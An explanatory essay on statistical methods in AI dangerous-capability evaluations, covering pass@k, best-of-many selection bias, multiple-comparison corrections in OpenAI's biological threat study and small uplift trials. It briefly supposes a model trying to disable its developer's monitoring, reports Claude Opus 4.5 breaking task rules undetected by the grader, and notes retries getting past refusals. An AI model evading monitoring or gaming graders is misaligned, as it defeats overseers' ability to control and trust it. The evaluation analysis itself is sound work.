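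Retries can also overcome a model's refusals. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused AISI's shorter hacking tasks, and AISI got around this by repeating the refused tasks a few times. A safeguard that works in most attempts gives little protection against someone who can retry.

The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. This is often easy in hacking, where an attack either opens the system or doesn't. It is harder when checking an answer takes expertise or laboratory work. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) gave Llama 3 models up to 10,000 attempts at mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for more than 95% of the problems, but common methods of picking the right answer, such as choosing the most frequent one, stopped improving after several hundred attempts. A novice with 30 proposed fixes for a failed experiment, one of them correct, might have to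 try most of them in a laboratory, so pass@30 would greatly overstate how much the model helped.

Finally, failed attempts must not carry a penalty. Anthropic describes attacks on web applications as more forgiving than other kinds because an attacker can test them locally and loses less by failing. It concludes that a model with only a moderate success rate could still help with these attacks. Breaking into remote servers is less forgiving because real systems change quickly and resist repeated intrusion attempts.

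### When failure is costly

If a failed attack can alert the defenders, the success rate per attempt matters much more. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability *p*, that each failure has a probability *d* of being noticed, and that the defenders shut the attacker out as soon as they notice. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

*p*/(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts is certain to succeed eventually if there is no risk of detection. If defenders notice one failure in ten, its chance falls to 34%, and if they notice half, to about 10%. A model that succeeds in 50% of attempts would still have a 67% chance against defenders who notice half of all failures. The two models would look fairly similar at pass@30, with scores of 79% and 100%, although the second is seven times as likely to succeed when defenders notice half of all failures.

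The same reasoning applies to a model that might act against its developer's wishes. If the developer is likely to catch a failed attempt to disable monitoring, and would then withdraw the model, the relevant number is the chance of success on the first attempt. A pass@30 score would make the model look far more dangerous than it is.

For its tests of attacks on remote servers, Anthropic says models would probably need to succeed consistently before they could meaningfully assist in cyber operations. Its score for those tests, 5 of 9 at pass@30, doesn't show whether the model was consistent. Anthropic also notes that a high score over many attempts may not directly help novices who need the model to do everything, though it could help experts. Anthropic had good reasons to report pass@30, but per-attempt success rates would have been more useful for some of the questions it raised.

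Neither measure is always the cautious choice. Pass@k is the safer basis for ruling out a capability, but it reaches its ceiling sooner, after which it can't measure further progress. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so a successor could be far more reliable without scoring higher.

### Choosing the best prompt or model version

Evaluators also take the best of several results when they try different prompts, scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) or versions of the model and report the highest score. Each setting may have only one score, so the report can give the impression of a single test.

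Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.5, some of them without safety training. Some checkpoints did better in biology and others in cyber or autonomous work. Anthropic combined the scores from all of them in its final assessment, and many of its published results on dangerous capabilities come from whichever checkpoint scored highest. OpenAI's table also gives the higher of two scores on a test of whether Astra can predict how changes to a protein affect its function. The released model scored 0.40, and a version trained to be helpful without safety restrictions scored 0.35.

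Both companies' choices err on the side of caution. If even the highest score is below the threshold for concern, as OpenAI's 0.40 was below 0.60, reporting that score strengthens the case for ruling out the capability. But the highest scores from different snapshots can describe a model that doesn't exist, with the biology skills of one snapshot and the hacking skills of another. An outside attacker can choose among prompts and scaffolds, so picking the best result across prompts imitates what an attacker could do. Attackers can't normally choose an unreleased snapshot, so picking the best result across snapshots adds a safety margin.

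The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, because picking the highest favors luck as well as quality. Suppose a team tests ten prompts, each with a true success rate of 30%, and runs each prompt 20 times. The best prompt will score 46% on average. If the team set an alarm at 40%, a single prompt would trigger it 23% of the time, but at least one of the ten would trigger it 92% of the time.

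The team can correct this by testing the winning prompt again. In 20 new runs, its expected score is 30%, because luck in the first runs doesn't carry over. If some prompts are better than others, the winner will keep part of its lead. When the prompts' true scores vary about as much as luck makes the measured scores vary, the winner will keep about half of its lead on average.

New runs on the same tasks are not always enough. A team that has spent weeks improving a prompt may have fitted it to quirks of those tasks, and repeating the runs will not remove that advantage. To remove it, the team needs fresh tasks. It can set some tasks aside at the start, choose the best prompt using the rest, and report that prompt's score on the tasks it set aside.

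*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) documents the problem on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Some developers could test many private variants and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

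The gap between the identical copies can only be noise. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equally good variants will score about 20 points too high on average. The standard deviation is illustrative, and Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so this isn't an estimate of how much Meta gained. Votes cast after the variant is chosen don't have this bias, but if a leaderboard pools them with the earlier votes, some of the bias remains. With three new votes for every old one, a 20-point excess falls to about 5 points.

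Fresh tasks also help show whether a model's score depends on having seen the test during training, which is a separate problem from noise. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different, publicly known flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, compared with 100% on the original, and Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 11.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder, and the two versions may be scored differently, so prior exposure probably explains only part of the drop. Astra still outscored Sol on the fresh tasks, which is good evidence that its advantage was real.

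Taking the highest score also selects for grading errors. Anthropic found this on tasks that asked Claude Opus 4.5 to speed up code without using certain methods. Its scaffold kept prompting the model to look for further improvements, and the model often responded by breaking the rules in ways the grading program didn't catch. Anthropic stopped relying on those tasks. A team that reports only its best run should check that run especially closely, since the highest score is more likely to be faulty than a typical one.

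Reporting the average as well as the best result helps readers judge how much the best result depends on selection. On Anthropic's unrestricted version of the code task, both the best and the average speedup for Opus 4.5 exceeded the 100x threshold. On a task that involved improving a weaker model's performance, Opus 4.5's best score was 0.975, above the threshold of 0.9, but its average was below it, so it could clear that threshold but not dependably.

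Comparisons between models should use the same measure for each model. AISI's chart of progress through The Last Ones shows averages over ten runs for most models and labels the exceptions as best attempts. These labels are essential because a weaker model's best attempt can look better than a stronger model's average.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

A determined attacker might make thousands of attempts, far more than most evaluators can run on long tasks. Several research teams have tried to predict results at that scale from smaller samples.

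Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solves often rises smoothly over thousands of attempts. On a benchmark of software repairs, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% within 250. They fitted a curve to such results, which suggests that evaluators could measure the share solved within a few attempts and extrapolate to many.

The smooth rise is surprising at first, because the chance of failing every attempt at a single task falls exponentially with the number of attempts. A task with a 50% success rate has a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after ten attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the mix of tasks. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and later gains come from tasks with very low success rates. If success rates are spread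 evenly between 0% and 100%, for example, the share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred.

The prediction therefore depends on how many tasks have success rates just above zero, which is what a small sample measures worst. Sol's results on SRE-Bench illustrate this. It left 31.3% of the tasks unsolved after four attempts, and its score after 100 attempts depends on what one assumes about them:

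- If Sol can't solve any of them, its score will stay at 68.7%.
- If it has a 2% chance per attempt on each, its score will rise to about 96%.
- If success rates across all the tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves, the one that matches Sol's scores at one and four attempts predicts about 85%.

Four attempts per task are too few to show which is right. A model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail all four 92% of the time, so its results would usually look the same as if the task were impossible for it.

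*Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard ways of fitting these curves predict poorly when data are limited. The paper proposes a method based on the beta distribution and recommends making more attempts at the harder tasks, which makes sense because another run on a task the model always solves adds almost nothing to the forecast. The forecast still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and a benchmark may include tasks the model can never solve, which a beta distribution doesn't allow for.

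*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) addresses a related problem. A developer may test a few thousand requests before release, while users send millions afterwards, and the worst of those may be far more likely to produce a harmful answer than any request in the test. The method estimates the probability of a harmful answer for each test request, then extrapolates from the distribution of the highest probabilities to a larger number of requests. The forecasts remained accurate for up to a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. In one set of tests, on requests for dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

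A factor of ten is good accuracy for such a rare event, but it can still be too imprecise to settle a decision. If the forecast for one request is a 1% chance of a harmful answer, the true chance could be 0.1% or 10%. Someone who sent that request 30 times would have a 3% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in the first case and a 96% chance in the second. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the test requests. Attackers who search for the request that works best will break that assumption, so the developer would need to test with similar searches before relying on the forecast.

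## OpenAI's 2024 biological threat study

Testing many outcomes causes the same problem as picking the best of many scores, and researchers usually correct for it by requiring stronger evidence for every result. OpenAI applied this correction in January 2024, in an early randomised experiment on whether an AI model helps people plan a biological attack. A critic soon argued that the correction had hidden a real effect.

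### The experiment

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each cohort, OpenAI randomly assigned half the participants to use only the internet and half to use GPT-4 as well, which made four groups of 25.

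Each participant had five hours for five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from ideation to release. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it. Walsh (2024) points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone with one early mistake could score about the same as someone who found nothing useful.

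With GPT-4, accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points among experts and 0.41 among students. The other three outcomes showed no clear difference. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version, so the experts' larger gain could be due to either their training or their model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI later randomly assigned both experts and novices to the ordinary and research versions of GPT-4o, which makes it possible to separate the effect of training from that of the model.

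OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that none of the differences was statistically significant, but added that the research version may help experts find information about biological threats. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that difference and had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

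The text gives no confidence intervals or p-values for the average gains, but the footnote gives enough information to estimate an interval. OpenAI used one-sided t-tests, which test only for an improvement. With 25 people per group, a gain is significant in such a test if it is at least 1.68 times its standard error. The footnote doesn't name a cohort, but it almost certainly applies to the experts, whose gain was much larger. If so, their standard error was at most 0.52 points, and the usual two-sided 95% interval is no wider than −0.2 to 1.9 points. GPT-4 may have given the experts almost no help, or raised their average score by nearly two points.

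### Three ways to correct for many tests

OpenAI ran a separate test for each outcome, task and cohort. It doesn't state the total, but five outcomes, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests. If GPT-4 had no effect, 50 tests at the 5% level would produce 2.5 false positives on average.

For 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and for 50 it is 92%. OpenAI's tests were not independent, because the same people did all five tasks, so false alarms would tend to come in clusters and the chance of at least one would be below 92%.

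The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk of a false alarm among the tests, so with 50 tests and a permitted risk of 5%, each test would need a p-value below 0.001. This works because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the tests' separate chances, here 50 × 0.001 = 5%, however the tests are related. When the tests overlap heavily, the real risk is well below 5% and the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

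Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never yields fewer significant results. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. It would not have helped OpenAI, because no result passed the Bonferroni threshold, which is also Holm's first threshold.

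False discovery rate control instead accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share among the results reported as significant. In the most common version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the threshold for the smallest of 50 p-values is 0.05/50, the threshold for the second smallest is 2 × 0.05/50, and so on. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. The limit on the expected share of false alarms holds if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

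The table applies all three methods to five invented p-values.

| p-value | No correction | Bonferroni | Holm | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | Significant | Significant (limit 0.01) | Significant (limit 0.01) | Significant (limit 0.01) |
| 0.012 | Significant | No (0.01) | Significant (0.0125) | Significant (0.02) |
| 0.025 | Significant | No (0.01) | No (0.0167) | Significant (0.03) |
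| 0.045 | Significant | No (0.01) | No (already stopped) | No (0.04) |
| 0.200 | No | No (0.01) | No (already stopped) | No (0.05) |

Unlike Holm's method, false discovery rate control could have changed OpenAI's result. If ten of the 50 p-values had been 0.008, none would have passed Bonferroni, but all ten would have counted as discoveries under false discovery rate control, because the tenth threshold is 0.01. A model that helps a little with many things tends to produce this pattern.

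### How much power the correction costs

With only 25 people per group, OpenAI's study had limited statistical power even before any correction for multiple comparisons. The table shows the chance that a one-sided t-test on a single task detects a real improvement of a given size, measured in standard deviations of individual scores.

| Number of tests | Bonferroni threshold | Improvement of 0.5 standard deviations | Improvement of 0.8 standard deviations |
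|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 54% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 27% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 19% | 56% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 8% | 34% |

If the footnote refers to the experts, their gain in total accuracy was at least 0.47 standard deviations. After a correction for 50 tests, the study would fail to detect a true improvement of about that size on a single task 92% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, OpenAI would have needed about 126 people per group, compared with about 50 people per group for a single uncorrected test.

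OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. It kept the sample small partly because of cost and partly because every participant learns something about creating biological threats, and it wanted to expose as few people as possible. This risk makes it more important to use an analysis that doesn't waste data.

### Did the correction hide a real effect?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that it did. He said the Bonferroni correction is meant for studies in which a researcher tries many unrelated comparisons and reports whichever one gives a significant result. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and according to its own footnote, a single test of that question would have been significant.

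Marcus is right about the choice of test. The Bonferroni correction suits a claim picked from 50 possibilities, such as "GPT-4 helps students with the acquisition task", but OpenAI's main conclusion was about whether GPT-4 helps at all. Testing each task separately ignores that most of the differences point the same way, which is the best evidence of a small, general effect.

Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. When OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. Marcus compares this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same experts did every task, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it would probably lead on all of them. For example, if participants' scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.5, a group given a useless model would have about a 1 in 6 chance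 of having the higher average score on all five.

Marcus also notes that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it. That is a fourfold difference, but a gap of only three people. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17, and Marcus singled out the task after seeing the results.

A developer who ran 50 uncorrected tests on every model would raise alarms over harmless models most of the time. That is a good reason to correct when running 50 tests, but Marcus was asking for only one, of total accuracy among experts. A better argument for correcting is that this total is one of ten possible totals (five outcomes in two cohorts), and ten independent tests of a model that gives no help have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result.

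How much the footnote should worry readers therefore depends on how OpenAI selected total accuracy. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, a test chosen in advance would be significant 54% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no effect, so a significant result would multiply the odds of a real effect by about 11. If the result were instead the best of ten independent totals, it would multiply the odds by at most 2.5, because at least one of the ten would be significant 40% of the time even with no effect.

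The report mentions no analysis plan registered in advance, so readers can't be sure which figure is closer to correct. But accuracy was the natural choice of main outcome, because OpenAI listed it first and its graders scored it against fixed rubrics. GPT-4 probably helped the experts somewhat, and calling the result "not significant" understates the evidence.

Later accounts omit much of this detail. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, reports that the study found no statistically significant uplift. Walsh writes that the results would have been significant without the correction, but OpenAI, in its footnote, says this only about total accuracy.

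### Choosing one outcome in advance

Marcus called for a larger study of experts with a single pre-registered test. A single test would make much better use of the data. Suppose a model improves accuracy by 0.4 standard deviations on each of five tasks, and scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3. Adding the scores together cancels some of the noise, so the total improves by 0.6 standard deviations. With 25 people per group, one test of the total would detect this improvement 68% of the time. Separate tests with a correction for 50 comparisons would detect an improvement on at least one of the five tasks at most 20% of the time.

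If OpenAI had registered total accuracy among experts as its primary outcome, it would have had to report a significant uplift, and the correction for multiple comparisons would not have been in dispute. But it could also reasonably have registered total accuracy for both cohorts combined. Averaging the experts' gain of 0.88 points with the students' 0.25 gives about 0.57, and the footnote doesn't make clear whether that would have been significant.

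A total can also hide a dangerous result. If a model raises scores by two points on one task and does nothing for the other four, the average rises by only 0.4 points, even though that task could be the step that stops most would-be attackers. Developers could register the total as the primary outcome and use false discovery rate control to decide which tasks to examine further. If they already know which step is the bottleneck, they should make it the primary outcome.

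A registered outcome would not have settled whether 0.88 points matters. OpenAI said it did not know how large an increase would be meaningful.

### Testing against a harmful effect size

OpenAI's report notes that most statistical methods aim to limit false alarms, but that in tests of dangerous capabilities a miss may do much more harm. Its analysis still capped the risk of any false alarm at 5%, while the risk of missing a half-standard-deviation improvement was 46% before correction for multiple comparisons and 92% after. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends reporting p-values both with and without correction, and planning for at least 95% power. Reaching that power for a half-standard-deviation improvement takes about 88 people per group, assuming a single one-sided test with no correction.

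A more direct solution is to reverse the burden of proof, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do, by testing whether the uplift is below a harmful size set in advance. A study can show that an effect is smaller than a stated size, so Marcus's objection that nobody can prove a null hypothesis holds only for an effect of exactly zero.

If the footnote refers to the experts, the upper 95% limit on their average gain is at most about 1.8 points. OpenAI could then have ruled out an uplift of two points, but not an uplift of one point, because the observed gain of 0.88 was too close to one.

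The sample size needed for such a test depends on how much the model helps. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.9 points and the model doesn't help at all, a study needs about 45 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point uplift. If the model adds half a point, the study needs about 180 people per group.

A developer that wants to claim that uplift is below the limit on every task doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. The claim requires clearing every task, so if one task is dangerous, the developer can make the claim only by wrongly clearing that task, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. However, harmless models will often fail. If each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless model, the model passes all five only 33% of the time.

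Without a test of this kind, a developer can mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with no statistically significant result, but concludes that neither of the two models it compared offers novices material uplift.

Hierarchical models are a compromise between testing a single total and testing each task separately. They estimate the average effect and how much the effect varies between tasks, then move each task's estimate towards the average, with the noisiest estimates moving most. Pilditch used one to check whether stopping tests early had distorted the results in nine settings. Analysed separately, the results supported the conclusion that early stopping had made no meaningful difference in six settings and were inconclusive in three. After pooling, they supported it in all nine.

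Pooling can also make a dangerous task look ordinary. Suppose the estimated gains on five tasks are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.8 points, each with a standard error of 0.8, and the true gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5. Pooling would shrink the largest estimate from 1.8 to about 1.1. That is sensible if the 1.8 is mostly luck, but if the AI model is unusually helpful with that task, the adjustment hides how much it helps. Evaluators should publish the original estimates alongside the pooled ones.

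Amazon still uses the Bonferroni correction, as part of a stricter rule that also sets a minimum effect size. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counts uplift as material only if at least one measure of plan quality shows a gain that is significant after correction and is at least 10% of the measure's range. The measure must meet both conditions when people write a plan from scratch and also when they revise an existing one.

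Setting these criteria before the study prevents arguments like the one over OpenAI's footnote, but the rule still puts the burden of proof on whoever says the model is dangerous. If the true gain on a measure is exactly 10% of its range, the observed gain will reach 10% only about half the time in each comparison, and about a quarter of the time in both if the errors are independent. The significance test reduces that further. On OpenAI's scale of 1 to 10, the minimum gain would be 0.9 points, so the experts' gain of 0.88 would have been just below it.

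## Biological uplift trials with few participants

OpenAI's study had 25 people in each group. Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 had 8 to 10, and the company compared the result with a numerical threshold for stricter safeguards. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 novices for a laboratory trial, but so few finished the work that the main comparison was between four people and five.

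### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Two other groups also had a Claude model with safeguards removed, Opus 4 for one group and Sonnet 4 for the other. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divided each Claude group's average by the control average, which gave uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. By its analysis, a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. All participants, with or without Claude, made critical errors.

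Opus 4 was therefore below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out needing stronger safeguards. As a precaution, it released Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, while Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary ones. Other evidence also supported caution. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process, and the model's best of five attempts at an automated virology task scored 0.83, above Anthropic's alarm level of 0.80.

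The upper threshold was impossible to reach. Nobody can score more than 100%, so with a control average of 25% the ratio can't exceed 4. A ratio of 5 would have required a control average of 20% or lower.

### The interval around a ratio

Anthropic reports the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% but doesn't explain the ±. Suppose that it is the standard deviation of individual scores, that each group had nine people, and that scores roughly follow a bell curve. If the true ratio is *R*, the Opus 4 average minus *R* times the control average should be close to zero. A method named after the statistician Edgar Fieller keeps every *R* for which the difference is small enough to be due to chance:

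(63 − 25*R*)² ≤ 2.12² × (13²/9) × (1 + *R*²)

The factor 2.12 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval with two groups of nine. Solving for *R* gives an interval from 1.8 to 4.1, so the data are compatible with an uplift well below or far above Anthropic's lower threshold.

| Meaning of "±13%" | 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift ratio |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 4.1 |
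| 95% margin of error on the average | 1.6 to 4.9 |
| Standard error of the average | 1.0 upwards, with no upper limit |

The last reading is unlikely, because it implies that individual scores varied almost as much as mathematically possible. But all three intervals include 2.8.

Most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the control group, because an error of four points is about a sixth of its 25% average but only about a sixteenth of 63%. If one of the nine control participants had scored 22.5 points lower, the control average would have been 22.5% and the ratio would have been 2.8.

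The trial is much better evidence that Opus 4 helped at all. On the first reading, the 95% interval for the difference in scores is 25 to 51 percentage points. Showing that the ratio is below 2.8 is far harder. If the true averages were 25% and 63%, Anthropic would have needed about 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing this.

Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass. On the same assumptions, Sonnet 4's interval runs from 1.2 to 2.7, and its upper end is just below the threshold, so treating the two models differently is defensible. It would have been easier to defend if Anthropic had published the individual scores.

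### Counting critical failures

By April 2026 Anthropic had replaced the ratio with a count of errors. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The rubric lists 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group using the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

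The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos group did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. In an earlier trial, users of Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 users. Anthropic notes that the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, but with ten people in each group, chance could also explain why users of the older model did better.

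A fixed limit on errors avoids dividing by a noisy control average, and small groups are more informative when the result is far from the limit. Even the best protocol written with Mythos had two critical failures, so none of the 12 participants got below the limit of 1.8. If half of all such biologists could do so, the chance that none of 12 would is about 1 in 4,000. The trial is weaker evidence about exceptional people, and an attacker may need only one. No participant wrote a complete protocol, but up to 22% of similar biologists being able to write one with the model's help would still be compatible with that result.

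Anthropic also asked ten such biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. One plan that graders considered both highly uplifted and credible could have counted as a notable result, but none met that standard. This rule is sensitive to rare successes, but ten failures can't rule out a success rate of one in ten.

In September 2026, MCNAIR published an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. It notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and that the assessment has shifted from novices to whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. MCNAIR urges Anthropic to run larger trials with people. According to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's revised threshold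 covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, and Anthropic says its models don't meet it even though they may provide significant uplift. A trial could therefore find a large uplift without showing that a model had crossed the threshold.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. Hong and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Active Site, tested practical skill in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless or low-risk, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who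 had used AI.

The team registered the trial before it began. The primary outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%; p = 0.759).

The team had planned a one-sided test for an improvement, but the difference on the primary outcome was slightly in the opposite direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

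| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Planned, primary |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | Planned, secondary |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | Planned, secondary |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | Planned, secondary |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | Planned, secondary |
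| A typical task, from a pooled model | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | Unplanned |

### Planned and unplanned analyses

Hong and colleagues registered a detailed analysis plan after the trial had started but before they knew which participants had used AI. In the plan, they replaced the original test with Fisher's exact test because so few people had succeeded. After the trial, they also cut the amount of virus required in the virus task to a fifth of the original target, because participants had received too little material to reach that target. Both changes responded to what had happened in the laboratory, but a team that doesn't know which group is ahead can't easily choose a rule that favors one of them.

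The plan also included the four secondary outcomes. The strongest result was for cell culture, with a p-value of 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions. The team didn't correct for testing several outcomes, because it considered each task a distinct skill. The result with a p-value of 0.025 would not have been significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. A planned exploratory analysis found that people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (p = 0.02). These results suggest that AI helped with cell culture, though the case would be stronger if the team had made that task the primary outcome.

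The pooled estimate was unplanned. After the main analysis proved to have little power, the team combined all five tasks, including a preliminary exercise in measuring liquids, in a hierarchical Bayesian model. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all is about 86%, or odds of six to one. (The upper limit happens to match that for the primary outcome, which comes from a different calculation.)

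The team chose this model from four candidates after seeing the data, but this is less of a concern because all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates. A bigger weakness is that "a typical task" means a hypothetical new one, and the model's estimate of how much tasks differ is based on only five real tasks. Readers also cannot multiply 1.42 by itself to get the effect on a project with several steps. The model's estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

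Another exploratory analysis divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people with AI than without it had completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people must complete the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones, so a single early lead can carry through the whole task. The team's statistical model of this progress put the probability that AI helped between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

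### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size on the assumption that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% would with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. The true rates were much lower, and people who would fail with or without AI provide little information about its effect.

With five successes in the internet group, the AI group needed at least 13 to reach significance (p = 0.041), since 12 would have given p = 0.064. Thirteen successes is a rate of 16.9%, or 2.6 times the internet group's. Even if the model truly raised the rate to 16.9%, the AI group would often have fewer than 13 successes by chance, so the trial could reliably detect only larger effects.

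The next table shows the chance of a significant result, averaged over the numbers of successes each group might have, assuming that 6.6% of novices succeed without AI.

| True completion rate with AI | Multiple of the rate without AI | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 13% | 2.0 | 29% |
| 17% | 2.6 | 59% |
| 21% | 3.2 | 79% |
| 27% | 4.1 | 95% |

By the usual standard of 80% power, the trial could reliably detect only a more than threefold increase in the completion rate. If AI had doubled the rate, the trial would have missed the effect about 70% of the time. Hong and colleagues give somewhat higher figures, including 73% power for the effect in the 17% row, but Fisher's exact test is conservative when successes are rare.

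The confidence interval is a better guide to what the result rules out, because it uses the trial's data. The trial excludes an effect larger than about 2.6 times in relative terms, and a rise of more than 6.9 percentage points in absolute terms. The absolute limit is more reassuring. A rise of 6.9 points from 6.6% would only about double the rate. The true rate without AI may be well below 6.6%, but then even a larger multiple would add few successes.

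### Three readings of the null result

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and skilled forecasters to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The trial's confidence interval rules out a gap that large. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The result reassured some of the forecasters. Of the 65 who answered again after learning it, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

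That modest revision seems about right. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn many novices into competent laboratory workers, because even with AI the true completion rate was probably below 13%.

Others regard the result as a floor effect: the core tasks were so hard that the trial had little chance of detecting the difference AI made. The cell culture result supports this reading, because more than half of the participants succeeded at that task and AI appeared to help. The molecular cloning result doesn't fit as well. Few participants succeeded at that task, but this partly reflects a weakness of the AI models, which often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials.

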